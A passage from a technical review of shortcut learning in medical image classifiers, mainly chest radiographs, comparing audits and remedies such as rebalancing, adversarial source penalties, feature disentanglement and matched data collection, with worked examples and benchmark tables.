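Of these audits, *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a joint ablation. The researchers black out a box around each anatomical region, singly and in combination, because an answer may depend on several regions jointly. They then measure how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. Their method could reveal that two regions are redundant, but it can't distinguish the cues within a box. A larger black area may also lower the probability by itself, so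 here too the combinations need controls that black out an equal area.

Other researchers look for cues in a model's internal representation. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that a model separating normal from abnormal CheXpert images relied heavily on a concept labelled "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), AI agents inspect the features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks a representation into many rarely active parts) finds in a pneumothorax classifier. Each agent receives the five training images on which a feature is most active and labels whether the feature reflects a device, a border, text, positioning or another spurious cue. This can quickly produce a long list of candidates. But the agent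 sees only where the feature is active, so it could mistake a feature that responds to scanner contrast inside the lungs for a sign of disease.

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined 13 automatic detectors to look for traces of sex, age and race in several pretrained models. In a trial of 12 detectors on artificial data, three flagged a shortcut in every data set that contained none, and four never flagged one, however strong the planted shortcut was. Only the other five responded to the shortcut. On CheXpert, between three and five of the ten most reliable detectors found traces of sex. Brown and colleagues' results show that such traces don't establish that a diagnosis depends on them.

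Redundant cues are hardest to separate when auditors only observe a model and don't edit its inputs. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 simple classifiers to successive stages of MedCLIP to see where its confidence rose. Confidence for images with and without drains diverged late in the network. For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence rose early, as one would expect for noise spread over the whole image. But images from one of the two manufacturers carried an "R" in the corner, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the network was responding to the machine or the letter. That manufacturer's test images also included only four cases of pneumothorax. Swapping the letters between the two manufacturers' images would help settle this.

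### Retrain, then audit again

After developers remove a cue and retrain the model, they need to test it for every cue, including those that seemed unimportant before.

In the invented example, suppose the developers neutralise A in every training image and the new network's accuracy is 0.98. When they also neutralise B in the test images, its accuracy falls to 0.56. It therefore depends on B far more than the old network, which lost only 0.01 without B when A was present. An accuracy of 0.80 that stayed near 0.80 without B would be better. Even then, the developers should test the network on images with the sources balanced or reversed, because a factorial test covers only the cues on their list.

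Published audits often check only the shortcut that the researchers tried to remove. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* describes adding generated images, with the projection reversed, to a biased training set for pleural effusion. The rate at which reversing the projection changed a prediction fell from 0.593 to 0.115. This is strong evidence that the new network relied less on projection, but the measure would not detect a switch to a cue that stays the same when the projection changes.

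Janizek and colleagues retrained their classifier with a penalty whenever the small network could guess the view (AP or PA) from the pneumonia score, after which the small network did no better than chance. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.747 on CheXpert but rose from 0.703 to 0.739 on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital. Three other corrections gave external AUCs between 0.648 and 0.715. Since the internal and external scores were now almost equal, the classifier probably hadn't switched to another shortcut peculiar to CheXpert, though it may have used one that works at both hospitals. Its last layer still separated AP from PA images, in a direction almost unrelated to disease, so a detector that looked only for traces of the view would have flagged it.

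*RoentMod* retrained a network on a mixture of real and edited images, and its AUC for oedema rose from 0.766 to 0.901 on NIH images and from 0.702 to 0.762 on CheXpert. A second audit found that adding one disease no longer raised the scores for most of the others, but the network now tended to underestimate a disease when another was present, because each edited training image had only one added finding.

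## Which remedies work when there are several shortcuts?

Remedies for shortcuts differ in what developers must know to apply them. To mask a region, paint out markers or match grey levels, they have to know the cue. For rebalancing, reweighting and adversarial training, they need a label for the confounder on every image, such as the hospital it came from, but don't have to know how it shows in the images. General data augmentation and pretraining require neither knowledge of the cue nor a confounder label. This difference matters a lot when cues are redundant, because a developer who has equalised lung size still has to deal with contrast, whereas penalising the model for recognising the hospital applies to lung size, contrast and cues nobody has thought of.

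### Two planted shortcuts

One detailed test of remedies against several shortcuts uses photographs, not medical images. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a data set called UrbanCars by pasting a car onto a background and putting another object next to it. A network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the urban cars have an urban background and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have country roads and animals at the same rates. The two shortcuts are independent within each class, so only 0.25% of the images have both an unusual background and an unusual object.

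The researchers measured reliance on shortcuts as the drop in accuracy between test images weighted like the training set and images with an unusual background, an unusual object or both. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on the test images weighted like the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points with an unusual background and by 11.2 points with an unusual object, but by 69.2 points, to 28.4%, with both. The joint drop is far larger than the sum of the single drops (26.5 points), so a developer who tested one shortcut at a time would have thought the network fairly robust.

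| Method | Labels or cues used in training | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | None | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | None | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO | Background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
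| Group DRO | Both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer ensemble | Both cues | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group of training images has the highest loss. When it had labels for one shortcut, it nearly closed the performance gap from that shortcut but more than doubled the gap from the other. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, tripled the gap from the background shortcut.

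Just Train Twice is designed to work without shortcut labels. A network is trained briefly, and the images it gets wrong are given more weight in a second round of training, on the assumption that they are the ones without the shortcut. The results depended on the length of the first round. After one epoch (one pass through the data), an ordinary network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. The method therefore corrected mainly for the background when the first round lasted one epoch, and mainly for the object when it lasted two.

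Some of the results that Li and colleagues count as amplifying a shortcut are much weaker. An augmentation method called CF+F widened the background gap only from 15.3 to 16.0 points while shrinking the joint gap from 69.2 to 19.4, a trade most developers would accept.

### Why one gap can widen

A wider gap doesn't have to mean that the network gives the other shortcut more weight. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves this for a linear classifier whose cues are independent within each class. Suppose that the shape of the car is correct 90% of the time and that the background and the object are each correct 95% of the time. By the rule used earlier for the marker, heart size and lesion, their weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 2.94. Now suppose that developers randomise the background in training, so that its weight falls to zero:

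| Test image | Score for the correct class before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object is unusual | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |
| Both are unusual | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.68 | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 |

The classifier now gets images with an unusual object wrong, although the object's weight hasn't changed, because the background no longer cancels out the misleading object. Alavi shows that in this model the worst group's accuracy never falls as developers deal with more shortcuts, even when accuracy falls for other groups.

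Li and colleagues ran four methods on UrbanCars twice, once with labels for only the background and once with labels for only the object. In all eight runs, the lowest accuracy among the groups they compared was higher than with ordinary training. For example, Group DRO with background labels raised accuracy on images with both an unusual background and an unusual object from 29.3% to 39.5%. Removing one shortcut can therefore help, but it can also make the model fail on cases that it used to get right. A hospital with many such cases could be worse off with the repaired model.

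Alavi also calculates how careful automatic editing has to be. A bad edit changes the true sign of the class but keeps the old label, as when a contrast correction erases the haze from a pneumonia image. If the true sign is correct with probability $p$ and the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts is $R$, the share of bad edits must stay below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},\qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

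With $p=0.9$ and one remaining shortcut that is correct 85% of the time, the limit is about 6%, compared with 50% when no shortcuts remain. The formula assumes that bad edits are equally common in both classes, which is unlikely for haze, but it suggests that few bad edits are tolerable when a repair is incomplete.

### The watermark on the cartons

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut already present in ImageNet. Many of its training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Even CLIP, pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned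 web images, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons.

The shortcut is real, but it probably doesn't explain most of the ResNet-50's drop. The average probability the network assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so the watermark must also have interfered with recognising the other objects.

ImageNet offers weaker evidence than UrbanCars that fixing one shortcut worsens another. Augmentation against texture and augmentation against backgrounds each increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so the six-point increase is a difference of three images.

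The researchers' own remedy, the last-layer ensemble, requires developers to know which kinds of shortcut exist but not which images contain them. Developers write one augmentation per shortcut, such as swapping the background. The augmentations share a feature extractor, but each has its own final layer, because an edit that hides one cue may make another more prominent. Another layer is trained to predict which augmentation an image resembles, and its predictions set the weight of each final layer at test time. On ImageNet, this cut the watermark gap from 25.4 to 6.2 points, but reduced the accuracy loss on images with altered textures only from 69.4 to 61.0 points.

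The method's success on UrbanCars is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the augmentations swapped exactly the two cues that the researchers had planted. For chest radiographs, developers would need an augmentation for every cue that reveals an image's source.

UrbanCars remains hard for newer pretrained models. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports that CLIP classified 50% of the images correctly overall and none in its worst group with both cues unusual. PRISM, a correction that gets its list of misleading attributes from a language model, raised the worst-group accuracy only to 1.6%. An overall accuracy of 50% is chance for two classes, so CLIP may have classified the cars by their surroundings or favoured one answer.

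### Penalising recognition of the source

Adversarial training is a common way to target the confounder instead of its cues. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers $z$. One classifier predicts the disease from $z$ and another, the adversary, predicts the source. The adversary learns to do this as well as it can, while the encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{disease}}-\lambda L_{\text{source}},$$

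so its loss falls when the adversary makes mistakes. In practice, developers reverse the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. If this works perfectly, $z$ contains nothing that reveals the source, whether that was lettering, lung size or noise.

Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, applied this to COVIDx. (The 2021 preprint appeared as Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues.) They kept three pretrained networks frozen and trained a small encoder on their output to distinguish normal lungs, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They then tested it on 31,530 radiographs from Chinese hospitals. These are the AUCs on that external set, averaged over the three classes:

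| Pretrained network | No remedy | Masking and equalisation | Source penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chest radiographs | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| COVID-Net | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The penalty raised the AUC by up to 0.13 and beat masking with equalisation by 0.03 to 0.06. That advantage is consistent but small, given standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.04 between training runs. For COVID-Net, adding the penalty to masked images didn't help. With the first network, the internal AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 while the external AUC rose, as one would expect if the encoder had lost some shortcuts. Even the best external result, 0.73, is far too low for diagnosis.

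A separate classifier then predicted the source from the encoder's output. Its AUC was 0.80 to 0.88 after masking and equalisation, but only 0.52 to 0.57 after the penalty. That drop doesn't prove that the encoder had removed the source information, because the classifier probably missed some that was still there. All 421 COVID-19 images came from four small collections that held only 28 other images, and everything else came from the RSNA set. An average AUC of 0.90 over three classes requires an AUC of at least 0.70 for COVID-19, even if the other two are perfect. The COVID-19 score alone could therefore separate the RSNA images from the rest with an AUC of at least about 0.65.

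### What complete confounding rules out

If every positive image comes from hospital A and every negative image from hospital B, any encoder that erases all information about the source $S$ also erases all information about the label $Y$, because $I(z;Y)=I(z;S)=0$.

Partial confounding causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose that both classes and both hospitals are equally common, and that a share $c$ of the images is either positive from A or negative from B. If $z$ is independent of the source, the classifier must label the same share of images positive at both hospitals, although the true shares are $c$ and $1-c$. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed $1.5-c$, which is 55% when $c=0.95$. A perfect disease detector would violate the independence constraint, because its output would predict the hospital correctly for 95% of the images.

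Developers can avoid this by comparing sources only within each class. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) proposes a penalty on $I(z;S\mid Y)$, which is zero for a perfect disease detector. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) shows that an encoder can't make $z$ independent of the source both within each class and overall when the sources have different proportions of positives.

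Under complete confounding, however, each class has only one source, so $I(z;S\mid Y)$ is zero for every encoder, even one that reads only the hospital's lettering, and the penalty has no effect. Rebalancing also fails, because there are no healthy images from hospital A to repeat. A detector of haze and a detector of lettering fit such data equally well, and no training method can distinguish between them without outside information, such as a lung mask, a network pretrained on other hospitals' labelled radiographs, or a few images that break the pattern. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the related point that adapting a model to a new source is impossible without overlap between the sources or further assumptions.

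### Disentanglement and rebalancing

Feature disentanglement keeps the information about the confounder but stores it separately. The encoder's output has two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the confounder, and training penalises statistical dependence between them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared three such penalties with adversarial training and with rebalancing, which repeats examples of the rare combinations of disease and confounder until all combinations are equally common.

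They used three tasks. The network had to separate low from high handwritten digits, with the thickness of the stroke as the confounder; detect pleural effusion in CheXpert radiographs, with sex as the confounder; and detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, where the confounder was an artificial noise filter. In training, 95% of the images followed the confounded pattern. In the "inverted" test sets, 95% went against it:

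| Method | AUC, digits | AUC, effusion | AUC, drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

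Penalising distance correlation, a measure that is zero only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, did best overall when combined with rebalancing. Penalising mutual information did about as well without rebalancing, but training on the radiographs took 52 minutes instead of 3. The advantage over rebalancing alone is clear only for the eye scans, where the confounder was artificial. For effusion, the difference between 0.85 and 0.84 is well within the variation between runs.

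The combination makes sense given the 55% limit. At 95% confounding, a network can't make the two parts independent and still predict both labels well. Rebalancing removes this conflict. That would explain why distance correlation failed on the radiographs when used alone, but not why mutual information succeeded.

The third penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, did worse than distance correlation when each was combined with rebalancing. Müller and Berens suspect that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler possible reason is that the penalty, as they define it, is smallest when $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same distribution, which is true even if they are identical copies of the same information.

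They also varied the strength of confounding from 70% to 98%. The remedies made little difference on the digits when confounding was 85% or lower, but some helped with effusion even at 70%. Above 90%, adversarial training without rebalancing got worse on the radiographs.

A nearest-neighbour classifier could still identify the patient's sex from $z_1$ in 67% of cases after rebalancing alone, but in only 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. The information about sex that remains in $z_1$ doesn't necessarily affect the diagnosis.

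Many features of a radiograph reveal the patient's sex, so the benchmark tests whether a remedy can suppress several cues to one confounder. It can't show whether the network switches to another confounder, because each task has only one confounder and the inverted test reverses only that one. Müller and Berens acknowledge this limit.

### Two or three confounders at once

Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, did tackle several confounders together. They extended an earlier method, MIMM, which minimises the mutual information between the features for the target and those for one confounder. In one experiment, the network had to tell younger from older people in brain scans. Sex was one confounder and the data source, a German or a British study, was the other. In another, it had to detect effusion in CheXpert images confounded by sex and age. Each confounder matched the label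 in 90% of the training images. These are the accuracies on test sets with both links reversed or both removed:

| Method | Brain, reversed | Brain, balanced | Effusion, reversed | Effusion, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| MIMM, one confounder | 45.7% | 58.9% | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| Rebalancing | 81.9% | 87.3% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| MIMM-X, both confounders | 82.8% | 82.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

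Dealing with only one confounder left the network close to or below chance on the reversed sets. But in the brain experiment, naming the other confounder accounts for only part of the improvement, because MIMM-X also changes how training weights the different losses. Without those changes, MIMM-X reached only 54.0% on the reversed brain scans.

Rebalancing matched MIMM-X on the radiographs and beat it on the balanced brain scans, but it made the training set 224% larger, which takes longer to process. Rebalancing quickly becomes less practical as the number of confounders grows. If each independent confounder matches the label in 95% of the images, discarding images until all combinations are equally common keeps 10% of the data for one confounder, 1% for two and 0.1% for three. When Li and colleagues discarded images to balance both UrbanCars shortcuts, accuracy on the training mixture fell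 from 97.6% to 71.1%. Repeating rare images avoids discarding data but gives a few images enormous influence.

Both methods also need someone to name and label the confounders in advance. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reports the same limitation for a method tested on everyday images. Its network still partly confused gender with make-up in celebrity portraits.

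Correcting the scores after training takes less work. In Kina and Petersen's drain experiment, 75% of the images with a drain and 25% of those without one showed a pneumothorax, assuming equal classes. A network that has learned these rates starts from odds of 3 to 1 when there is a drain and 1 to 3 when there isn't. Kina and Petersen recalibrate each group as if half its patients had a pneumothorax, which roughly means dividing the odds by 3 for images with a drain and multiplying them by 3 for the rest. The AUC on images with a pneumothorax or a drain but not both rose from 0.23 to 0.73, while the AUC on images with both or neither, which follow the training pattern, fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The network had evidently learned some signs of the disease as well as the drain.

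The correction requires knowing at diagnosis whether the patient has a drain, and Kina and Petersen tested it only on this shortcut. With several shortcuts, each combination would need its own calibration and enough patients of both classes. Under complete confounding, a group contains only one class, so it can't be calibrated.

### Collecting different data

Developers can avoid the problem by taking positives and negatives from the same hospitals, machines and months. The hospital then can't predict the label, no matter how many features reveal the hospital, and developers don't have to list those features. Müller and Berens point out that careful curation has improved results on outside data even when it left fewer images, whereas merging data from different hospitals can create strong confounding however large the dataset is.

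Matched data take longer to collect and include fewer cases. Early in an epidemic, a single hospital has few positive patients, which is why developers pooled collections in 2020. The results may also look disappointing, as BIMCV's did, because the easy shortcuts are gone. Matching by hospital still leaves confounders within the hospital, such as projection. A network trained only on one hospital's images may also fail elsewhere for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

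A better design is to collect both classes from several hospitals, in the same proportions at each. Adding the missing images to a confounded set isn't enough if the proportions still differ. Suppose a set has 1,000 positives from hospital A and 10,000 negatives from hospital B, and developers add 1,000 negatives from A. All the images from B are still negative, so a classifier that recognises only the hospital has an AUC of 0.955. Reweighting can't fix this without positives from B. If B's archive predates the disease, it can't contain any positives, so the developers should train the diagnostic classifier on A's images alone. They can still use B's images to pretrain the network on other findings.

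A small unconfounded set of images can also help repair a model. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* describes training a teacher network on a small subset without the bias, then using its internal layers to guide a larger student network, which would overfit if it trained on that subset alone. The student may still learn other shortcuts present in the subset, for example if all its ill patients were X-rayed in bed. Developers should keep some of the unconfounded images out of training, because they will need them to audit the repaired model.
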